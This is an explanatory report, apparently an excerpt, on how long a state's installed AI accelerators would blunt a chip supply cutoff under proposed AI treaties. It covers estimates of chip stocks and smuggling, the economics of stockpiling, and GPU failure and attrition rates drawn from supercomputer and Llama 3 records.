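# How long installed AI accelerators delay the effect of a chip supply cutoff

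## What a supply cutoff stops and what it leaves running

A supply cutoff is a decision by supplier states to stop delivering AI chips, or the parts and machines for making them, to another state. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train AI systems, and some of these proposals depend on control over chip deliveries. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so the governments that regulate those companies have considerable influence over their customers. But installed chips can run without further deliveries, so a state that breaks an agreement can keep using the chips it has even if its suppliers stop shipping the next day. The cutoff begins to affect the state only as those chips fail, fall behind newer ones or lose the maintenance they need. The delay is the time between the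 violation and the point where the cutoff denies the violator something that matters.

### The chips and the companies that make them

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training a network means running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly making small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs. Running the finished network to answer a request is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which an ordinary processor does slowly. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is faster because it has many circuits that do these multiplications at the same time, with very fast memory next to them so that they seldom wait for data.

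One arithmetic operation of this kind is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An H100 can perform just under 10^15 (a thousand trillion) FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them means little, so estimates usually use H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that a developer with one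 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The unit is a rough measure because it is based on specification sheets, and chips can perform quite differently in real use.

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, but other companies manufacture them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, three inputs limit how many chips the industry can produce. The first is the logic die, which does the arithmetic and has to be made on the most advanced production lines. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns the vast majority of those lines. The second is high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks next to the die and comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The third is CoWoS, the packaging process that joins die and memory into one unit. TSMC controls essentially all the capacity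 for it. Further up the chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

A buyer whom these companies refuse has no comparable supplier to turn to, so control over supply gives leverage. The lack of alternatives also makes chips easier to track through the supply chain than to find later. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend that inspectors track chips this way rather than rely on finding secret data centers. They argue that a covert data center may be hard to spot and that new training methods increasingly let many separate sites work together as one.

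### How a draft agreement would use the lever

The main example of an agreement that relies on controlling chip supply is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published it in November 2025. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many states as possible.

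The central rule would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Further training of models that already existed when the agreement began could use at most 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

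A limit on training has little effect unless someone can monitor the chips, so the draft also restricts where chips may be kept. Any set of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed that threshold. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

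The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed, which gives about 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip and 1.6 × 10^16 for all sixteen. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. An owner of 16 unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the lower limit fairly easily, but reaching the ban would be impractical.

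Members would have 120 days to locate their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. Inspectors would count a broken chip as working until someone had certified its destruction. This is a sensible precaution against hidden repairs, but it means the register would overstate how many chips still run.

Under the trade rules, an international technical body would have to authorise every sale of AI chips. It would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. The export controls would therefore mainly restrict non-members, and the right to buy chips would give them a reason to join.

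Chipmaking machines would face stricter rules than chips. Even a sale between two members would need the agreement of the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that chips have a fairly short-term effect because their lifecycle "is typically only a few years", while a factory can turn out chips for many years. They worry about a state that joins, builds up its own chip industry and then leaves. If they are right about chips, a cutoff would take a few years to wear down the stock a state already has. Whether that is a short delay depends on what the state could do in the meantime.

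A supply cutoff would fall under the trade restrictions the draft allows against a member that cheats, though the draft does not list it as a separate step. The technical body could presumably also refuse to authorise further deliveries. The Executive Council could demand extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come before any use of force.

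Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable all its larger clusters. The drafters evidently did not expect a halt in deliveries to be enough, and they acknowledge the concern that existing chips could leave other states too little time to react to a breach.

The Council decides by consensus, so on a literal reading it could not sanction the United States or China without that country's own consent. Other members could still act on their own, since the draft lets individual states take Protective Actions, which the Council reviews afterwards.

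### Controls that exist today

No agreement of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for one does not yet exist. Existing chip controls are national measures, chiefly American, and they change with the government of the day. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the recent changes. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sought to restrict access to US chips in order to preserve the American lead. President Trump scrapped it in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while putting a 25 per cent tariff on them. Congress has meanwhile moved toward tighter controls with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to verify that their chips remain in authorised locations. This inconsistency weakens the threat of a cutoff, because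 a buyer who cannot tell what would trigger one has less reason to avoid triggering it.

Chatham House also doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint. Smugglers reportedly move chips to China through third countries, and developers such as China's DeepSeek have built highly competitive models with limited hardware by using more efficient methods. Smuggling allows some deliveries to continue after the official ones have stopped. More efficient methods let a state get more out of the chips it already has, which lengthens the delay even if no new chips get through.

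### New chips, hidden chips and monitored chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for limiting or verifying AI development. It sorts their measures by the problem each one addresses, which helps show which chips a cutoff affects. The first problem is making sure that every newly made chip goes from the factory into a monitored facility. Some existing chips will be hidden, and the second problem is finding them. The third is making sure that nobody uses the chips in monitored facilities for a forbidden purpose.

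Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about controlling new chips. The supply chain is so concentrated that states could halt all production if they had to, and today a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to keep secret. They also consider monitored chips manageable, since in the worst case an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

Hidden chips may be the greatest concern. Satellites can reliably detect data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and looks from outside like any other air-conditioned building.

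A supply cutoff stops only new chips. Any hidden chips the state has keep running as before. Monitored chips can keep running too, because the power switch is on the violator's own territory. A government that openly breaks the agreement can send the inspectors home and go on using those chips without monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address this situation. Their analysis ends once someone detects a violation, and they leave open what response would deter one.

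Only three of the eight proposals they compare include export controls on AI chips. Four cap the size of a training run, at levels ranging from 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues to 10^27 in two of the others. A state needs more computing to break a higher cap, so it is more likely to still need the chip deliveries that a cutoff would stop.

### Stock and flow

A supply cutoff stops the flow of new AI chips into a state but leaves its stock of installed chips running. Suppose a state has 100 chips and buys 50 more each year. If its suppliers cut it off, it still has 100 chips the next day, and they compute as fast as before. It loses the 50 new chips it would have received each year. If no chips failed, it would have 100 chips after two years, instead of the 200 it would have had with normal trade.

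In reality some of the 100 will fail, and the stock will slowly shrink. It may grow at first, though, because chips that arrived just before the cutoff would still be coming online after it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts the lag between the delivery of hardware and its operation in a data center at weeks or months.

### Absolute and relative capacity

At the end of the second year, the state in the example still has 100 chips, so its absolute capacity, the amount of computing it has, is unchanged. Its relative capacity, how much computing it has compared with others, can fall in the same period. If a rival also started with 100 chips and kept buying 50 a year, the rival now has 200, and the first state's relative capacity has fallen from parity to half.

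An agreement and a national export control can be judged by different measures. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is absolute, so a run that size breaks the rule however many chips other states own. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hidden chips. They answer the objection that new production will soon dwarf the existing stock by noting that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", regardless of their share of the world total. Chatham House describes American controls on China as aiming to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time, which is a relative goal.

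The two measures can diverge quickly because the computing capacity added each quarter is growing fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that it has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

A cutoff can stop the supply of new chips only to a state that has to import them. A state with its own chip industry will still get some, and the cutoff can at most reduce their number or quality. Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that in China, for example, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports to the country paused. But a state that designs and assembles its own chips may still buy memory or lithography machines abroad, so a cutoff can extend to parts and equipment.

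A state's developers can also use chips without importing them, by renting remote access to another country's data center. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow even non-members to do this under monitoring, although it notes that the coalition could ban it. Without a ban, a state that had lost its chip deliveries could keep renting computing power from the countries that had stopped shipping to it.

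## Counting the chips already installed or stored

Any estimate of the delay starts from the number of chips the violator holds when deliveries stop. No government publishes that number, and chip companies seldom disclose exact sales. Researchers therefore estimate it from company accounts, purchase records, satellite images and customs data, each of which covers a different part of the stock.

### From company revenue to a world total

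Most public estimates go back to Epoch AI, which infers chip counts from revenue. Its *Methodology* describes how this works for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For example, the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, brought in $4.6 billion in the spring of 2025. At about $11,400 each, that is roughly 400,000 chips.

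Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's shipments outside China by October 2025 came to 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. So even for the company with the best disclosures, the count for one generation can be off by 15 per cent. Most of Epoch AI's confidence intervals are wider than that, with an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

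Other sellers disclose less. Epoch AI estimates Google's purchases from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs, and relies on outside analysts' volume estimates for Huawei. The estimates are therefore less reliable for Chinese-made chips, which matter a great deal if China is the state facing a cutoff.

Estimates based on sales records are also incomplete. Epoch AI covers only the largest designers of dedicated AI chips and leaves out unsold inventory. Its Nvidia figures also exclude gaming chips, which some AI developers use. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, because sales are growing so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of the stock. This is reasonable now, but it would not be after a cutoff, because the violator would have no new deliveries to outweigh its losses.

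The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI published in April 2026. Epoch AI put Google's share at about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten took a total of 20.2 million from Epoch AI's database. They call these "chips", but the close match suggests that they are H100-equivalents. Press reports still repeat an outdated total of more than 15 million from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), published in January.

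Quarterly additions to the world's stock of AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which doubles them about every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, two-fifths of what Google held nine months earlier. If the whole stock has also grown 2.5-fold a year, the world had about 32 million H100-equivalents in the middle of 2026 and will have about 50 million at the end of the year.

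A count therefore goes out of date quickly. If a state's stock has grown as fast as the world's, a count made nine months before the cutoff would be half the true figure at the cutoff.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI estimates who holds the chips by dividing sales among buyers, using company disclosures, media reports of large purchases and analysts' estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies this way. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million with no known owner, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

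The 1.12 million attributed to China, about 5.5 per cent of the total, are chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese companies bought openly. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad out of this figure. The world total still includes smuggled chips, since somebody bought them from the manufacturer, and they are probably among the 3.36 million that belong to "other" owners.

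Counts of chips by owner do not show where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the AI developer renting them, and it does not track the country in which a company keeps its chips. An estimate of a cutoff's effect has to separate ownership, location and use, because a state can keep running chips on its own territory, whoever owns them on paper, while a foreign government can shut off chips that the state's companies own or rent in its country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a rule that cloud companies identify their customers.

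### Looking for buildings and power

Unlike company accounts, satellite images can show where chips are. Epoch AI has combined them with building permits and company documents to catalogue the largest AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the catalogue accounts for 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, although Epoch AI had by then traced more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing power to a company. Epoch AI had looked only for large, conspicuous sites, so a government with more resources could probably find many more.

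A building of about 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, but cooling them takes an array of cooling towers. The array stands out beside such a small building, since only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres in the United States have even one cooling tower. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

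Electricity records can also help inspectors find AI data centers, which draw a large, steady load. However, cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories have similar loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Inspectors also need the local utility's records, which a violator would be unlikely to share.

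Analysts have to convert megawatts into chips because neither images nor power records show how many chips a building contains. Koopmanschap and Barten use about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI gives as 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so an upgrade can greatly increase a building's computing power without changing anything outside.

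### Reading customs records

Customs records can show chips that reached a country without the seller's knowledge, because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and the countries at either end of a shipment keep separate records. If someone sends a server from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, where the server went next, and China records an import from Taiwan, where it came from.

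*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in December by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of that gap is legal trade, because the trade code also covers ordinary servers, which can be sold to China legally and often travel through third countries. The paper uses prices to separate this trade from suspicious shipments. Servers that China imported through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The paper estimates that the suspicious trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

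Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a smaller gap in earlier records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Nanos and colleagues also state that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The number of chips depends on what the gigawatts refer to. If they are the total power of the data centers that house the chips, then at 1 to 1.1 kilowatts each, they amount to 1.3 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If they are the rated power of the chips alone, the number is about twice as high, because Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. The lower range is safer to use because it doesn't require guessing the mix of chip models.

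Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses a different method and reaches a lower figure. It estimates the total up to the end of 2025 in two ways. The first starts from criminal cases and press investigations into chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. Those cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that investigators discover between 10 and 80 per cent of such traffic. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers inside China by the volume each one sells. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

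The SemiAnalysis figure is about a year more recent, and Nanos and colleagues show that the average price of the suspicious servers jumped in 2026. Both estimates could be right if smugglers moved as much in that year as in all the years before. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to subscribers, so outsiders can check the trade statistics but not the gigawatt figures.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the most recent estimate of China's share, also uses customs data. It reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. According to a Taiwanese news report on the same figures, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the American share of new capacity reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China's share of the number of chips was about 18 per cent, nearly twice its share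 of computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

| Estimate | Covers | China's stock (H100-equivalents) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, from Epoch AI ownership data | Open purchases and Huawei chips, end of 2025 | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | End of 2025 | 1.8 million (1.4 to 2.7 million) | 9% (7 to 13%) |
| Epoch AI, from customs and production data | 2022 to mid-2026 | about 3 million, if the world had 32 million | about 10% |
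| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips only, December 2026 | 1.3 to 1.5 million, or about double | not given |

The estimates in the middle two rows agree fairly well, given that they rest on different evidence. China probably had nearly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and around 3 million by mid-2026. Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's total at the end of 2025.

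### Buying ahead of a cutoff

A state that expects a cutoff will stockpile beforehand. In *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (1985), Clas Bergström, Glenn Loury and Mats Persson studied how much of an essential import a country should keep in reserve when an embargo might come at any time and last for an unknown period. The country has to weigh the cost of holding the good now against how badly it would need it later.

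A simple version of the calculation shows what drives the decision. Suppose a buyer could purchase a unit today or in a year's time. Holding it for the year costs interest, and the unit also loses some of its value. In return, the buyer has it if a cutoff comes, when it would be worth several times the normal price. If d is the share of its value that the unit loses in a year, r the interest rate, p the chance of a cutoff within the year, and m the value after a cutoff as a multiple of today's price, buying early pays when

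(1 − d) × (1 + p × (m − 1)) > 1 + r.

Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and a cutoff would triple a good's value. Oil in a tank loses little, perhaps 2 per cent a year in leakage and storage costs, so buying it early pays once the chance of a cutoff within the year exceeds about 4 per cent. If a boxed AI chip loses 30 per cent of its value in a year because newer chips offer more computing for the same money, the chance has to exceed 25 per cent. On these assumptions, stockpiling unused chips makes sense only for a buyer who thinks a cutoff is quite likely.

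A company can install a chip, earn money from it every day and still have it when the cutoff comes, whereas a country that burns its reserve oil no longer has it. In the example, a chip that earned 35 per cent of its price in the first year would cover its loss of value and the interest, so buying early would make financial sense even without the threat of a cutoff. A buyer who fears a cutoff therefore has good reason to install chips early, as far as its buildings and power supply allow. Much of a state's preparation will take the form of a larger installed stock, with few chips in warehouses.

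Chip stocks also run out differently from oil reserves. A country that stores 90 days' worth of oil imports can replace those imports for 90 days without rationing, after which the stored oil is gone. Using chips does not consume them, so a stock of chips has no comparable end date. A country that doubles its chip stock before a cutoff doubles the computing it can do in each following year, until failures reduce the stock.

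Chinese companies have bought chips early several times. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 of Nvidia's A800 chips for $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The companies feared new American restrictions, and the United States banned exports of the A800 to China that October, before the 2024 deliveries were due.

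Chinese companies also ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, *The Information* reported. Nvidia's H20 sales were only $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in late April, because Washington stopped the trade that month. In both cases the buyers correctly anticipated restrictions, but most of their orders were still undelivered when the restrictions arrived, so reported orders are a poor guide to the size of a stockpile.

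Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US ban in April 2025, equal to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At around $12,000 each, $18 billion would buy about 1.5 million H20s, so each counts as about 0.15 of an H100. After the United States lifted its ban in July, the Chinese government restricted H20 imports, evidently because it preferred to build up its own industry.

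Huawei stored parts as well. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei had obtained them through other companies despite American export controls. Its Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these would make about a million chips, less any lost in packaging. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that Huawei had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung, before American restrictions took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million chips. After Huawei used up the TSMC dies, it would have enough memory left for about 600,000 chips with dies made in China.

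Stored memory keeps its value better than finished chips in storage. A finished chip's speed is fixed, so it falls further behind with every new generation. Chinese factories can combine stored memory with whatever logic die they are making at the time, including designs that did not exist when Huawei bought the stacks. Memory is also the part they have most trouble replacing, so a cutoff makes each stack more valuable. Stored logic dies have less of this advantage because their designs are fixed too. Memory does age, since newer designs need faster versions, but storing it doesn't waste computing power the way storing a finished chip does.

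### Errors that change the count

Smuggled chips are easy to count twice because the same chip can appear in evidence of both diversion and resale. The *Financial Times* found more than $1 billion of banned chips on sale in China between April and July 2025. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, and that $510 million of them reached China in April and May of that year. Epoch AI cannot tell how far the two sets overlap, so it treats diversion and resale as two estimates of the same quantity. Adding them would give 1.2 million H100-equivalents instead of Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000.

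Huawei's stored dies can also be counted twice. As Huawei uses them, they become Ascend chips, which appear in sales figures and in the 1.12 million attributed to China. An estimator should count each die either in the reserve or in the finished chips, which is hard without knowing how many dies Huawei has left.

Counts of shipped chips can also include chips that are not yet installed. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler that has not yet sent the chips on. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China or awaiting installation, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none reached China. When a cutoff begins, a country cannot use its uninstalled chips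 until it has powered buildings for them.

The last common error is to count only imports and leave out domestic production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the world adds 30 million H100-equivalents that year and Nvidia supplies half of them, 4 per cent of Nvidia's output would be 600,000, about half as much as all the chips attributed to China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory, so the effect of a cutoff on China depends partly on how many of those 13 million memory stacks are left.

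## Estimating how many chips still work after each year

How fast a state's stock of chips shrinks after a cutoff depends on the attrition rate, which is the share of installed chips that fail each year and never return to service, even after repairs. Published figures range from under 1 per cent a year to the claim that a chip lasts three years at most, mainly because they measure different things. Some are counts of errors, most of which disappear after a restart. Others come from company accounts, which spread a chip's cost over a chosen number of years whether or not the chip still works at the end of them. Estimating the delay requires the number of chips that fail permanently.

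### How chips fail

Some chips leave the factory with a defect, or have a bad connection from the assembly of the server. These tend to fail early, often while engineers are still testing the new machine. A long period with few failures follows, until ageing parts begin to wear out and failures rise again. Reliability engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve because of its shape. Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, followed the first part of the curve. In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), Cui, Patke and colleagues found that its A100s, Nvidia's leading chips of 2020, logged a serious error about every 9 minutes during testing and every 1.4 hours in regular service. (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is Nvidia's name for its chips.)

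Memory errors occur when a stored 0 occasionally flips to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, for example because charge leaks between neighbouring cells. The chip automatically corrects a single wrong bit in a short block of data. It can detect two wrong bits but not correct them, and the program using that memory usually crashes. The chip then marks the faulty row of memory and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. According to Nvidia's documentation, A100s and H100s can do this up to 512 times. A chip that runs out of spare rows where it needs them may keep producing errors until the operators replace it. On Delta, H100s averaged about one uncorrectable memory error per chip in ten years of running, three times the rate for A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, which is 96 gigabytes instead of 40 but has no more spare rows than the A100's.

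A chip can also lose contact with the rest of the machine. Chips in the same server exchange data over fast links, which Nvidia calls NVLink, and each chip has a small control processor that takes instructions from the driver software. Delta's A100s had 1,922 NVLink errors and 3,857 control-processor errors. Nearly all the control-processor errors left the chip unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the server. Occasionally a chip drops off the server's internal connection because a connector is loose or repeated heating and cooling has damaged the contact.

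### Thousands of errors and six dead chips

Cui and colleagues followed Delta's 448 A100s for 895 days and its 608 H100s for 146 days, up to March 2025. The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors, and the operators replaced four A100s that would no longer start. The H100s logged 1,821 errors, and the operators replaced two for memory faults. More than half of the A100 errors were of a type that buggy user programs can cause. Excluding those, the A100s logged about 1,500 errors for every chip replaced.

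The 448 A100s ran for 895 days, or about 1,100 chip-years, so four losses give a rate of 0.4 per cent a year. For the H100s, two losses in 243 chip-years give 0.8 per cent. Both rates are very uncertain because there were so few losses. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent for the A100s and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for the H100s.

A commercial fleet would probably lose a larger share of its chips than Delta did. Delta's A100s were busy 51 per cent of the time and its H100s 41 per cent, and liquid cooling kept both at or below 40°C on average. The H100s had been in regular service for only five months. The count also leaves out chips that failed during testing. Uncorrectable double-bit errors, most of them during testing, affected six of 848 chips of the A100's generation, according to an earlier paper on Delta, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on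 AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025). The operators probably replaced those six, which would add a one-off loss of about 0.7 per cent.

Even temporary faults reduce computing time. Each of Delta's GPU servers was down for an average of nine or ten minutes a day. One failed chip can halt a job that uses hundreds, so Cui and colleagues project that keeping a large job running 99.9 per cent of the time would take about 5 per cent spare capacity. A state that wants to train large models can therefore use slightly less than the full capacity of its chips, even on the first day.

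### Longer records from Titan and Summit

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran 18,688 Nvidia chips for nearly seven years until 2019. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 chip-years of its records in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* and found that a chip's reliability depended heavily on how well the machine removed its heat. Cold air entered each cabinet at the bottom and warmed as it rose through three tiers of chips. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival rates from a chart in a study of Titan. In the lowest tier, where chips did better than in the top tier, more than 95 per cent survived three years. Over six years, more than 90 per cent survived in that tier's best positions and a little over 60 per cent in its worst, equivalent to losing 1.7 and 8 per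 cent a year.

Titan's operators also had to rework the machine's chips three times, twice to fix the mechanical assembly and once to fix the circuit boards. A state under a cutoff might have to manage repairs on that scale without the manufacturer's help.

Summit, Titan's successor, had 27,756 of Nvidia's V100 chips. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) covers their memory errors from January 2020 to May 2022. Double-bit errors occurred 295 times, but on only 112 chips, or 0.4 per cent of them. Thirty-three chips had more than one, often within a day of the previous one, and the operators took 11 of these chips out of service. These figures don't give an attrition rate, because they leave out chips that failed in other ways, but they do suggest that a few weak chips cause most double-bit errors. The monthly number of these errors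 stayed roughly level, so the chips showed no sign of wearing out during this period.

Oles and colleagues found no significant link between memory errors and high temperatures on Summit. Errors were more likely on chips that had been used more heavily over their lifetimes, and on chips whose power use had swung widely in the previous 15 minutes. Differences in cooling may explain why heat mattered on Titan but not on Summit. Summit's water cooling kept most chips well within safe limits, while Titan's air cooling left some chips much hotter than others.

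### Where the 9 per cent figure comes from

Many discussions of chip life use an attrition rate of 9 per cent a year. It comes from Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article in the technology publication Tom's Hardware. Shilov took it from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. Scaling those 220 up to a year gives

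(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 per cent.

Meta's table lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 148 of the 419 interruptions, which is 35 per cent, but gives their share as 30.1 per cent, which would be 126. The percentage is probably wrong, because the table's counts add up to 419 only with 148. Using 126 would lower the annual figure to about 8 per cent. Including the table's other GPU categories, such as on-chip memory and the control processor, would raise it to 11 per cent.

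Meta was counting interruptions, so none of these figures is an attrition rate. One bad chip can interrupt a run several times before anyone identifies it, and many chips work again after a reset. Meta (2025) describes restarting the run quickly on healthy servers and warns that complex networks can lead engineers to blame the wrong component. Only three interruptions in the 54 days needed significant manual work. Meta does not report how many of the 220 faults ended with a scrapped chip. If one in ten did, attrition would be 0.9 per cent a year, close to the rate for Delta's H100s. It would reach 9 per cent only if every fault had destroyed a different chip.

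*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a training run with 504 GPUs, repeats an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. That is 17,500 failures a year, or 17.5 per cent of the number of chips, but it again counts failures rather than dead chips. Operators may also take a server out of use because it is slow or as a precaution, so the number of servers they set aside overstates the number of defects. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) warn that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01 per cent guarantees a failure every day. If that is a daily rate, it comes to less than 4 per cent a year, even if nobody repairs a chip.

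### The claim that chips last one to three years

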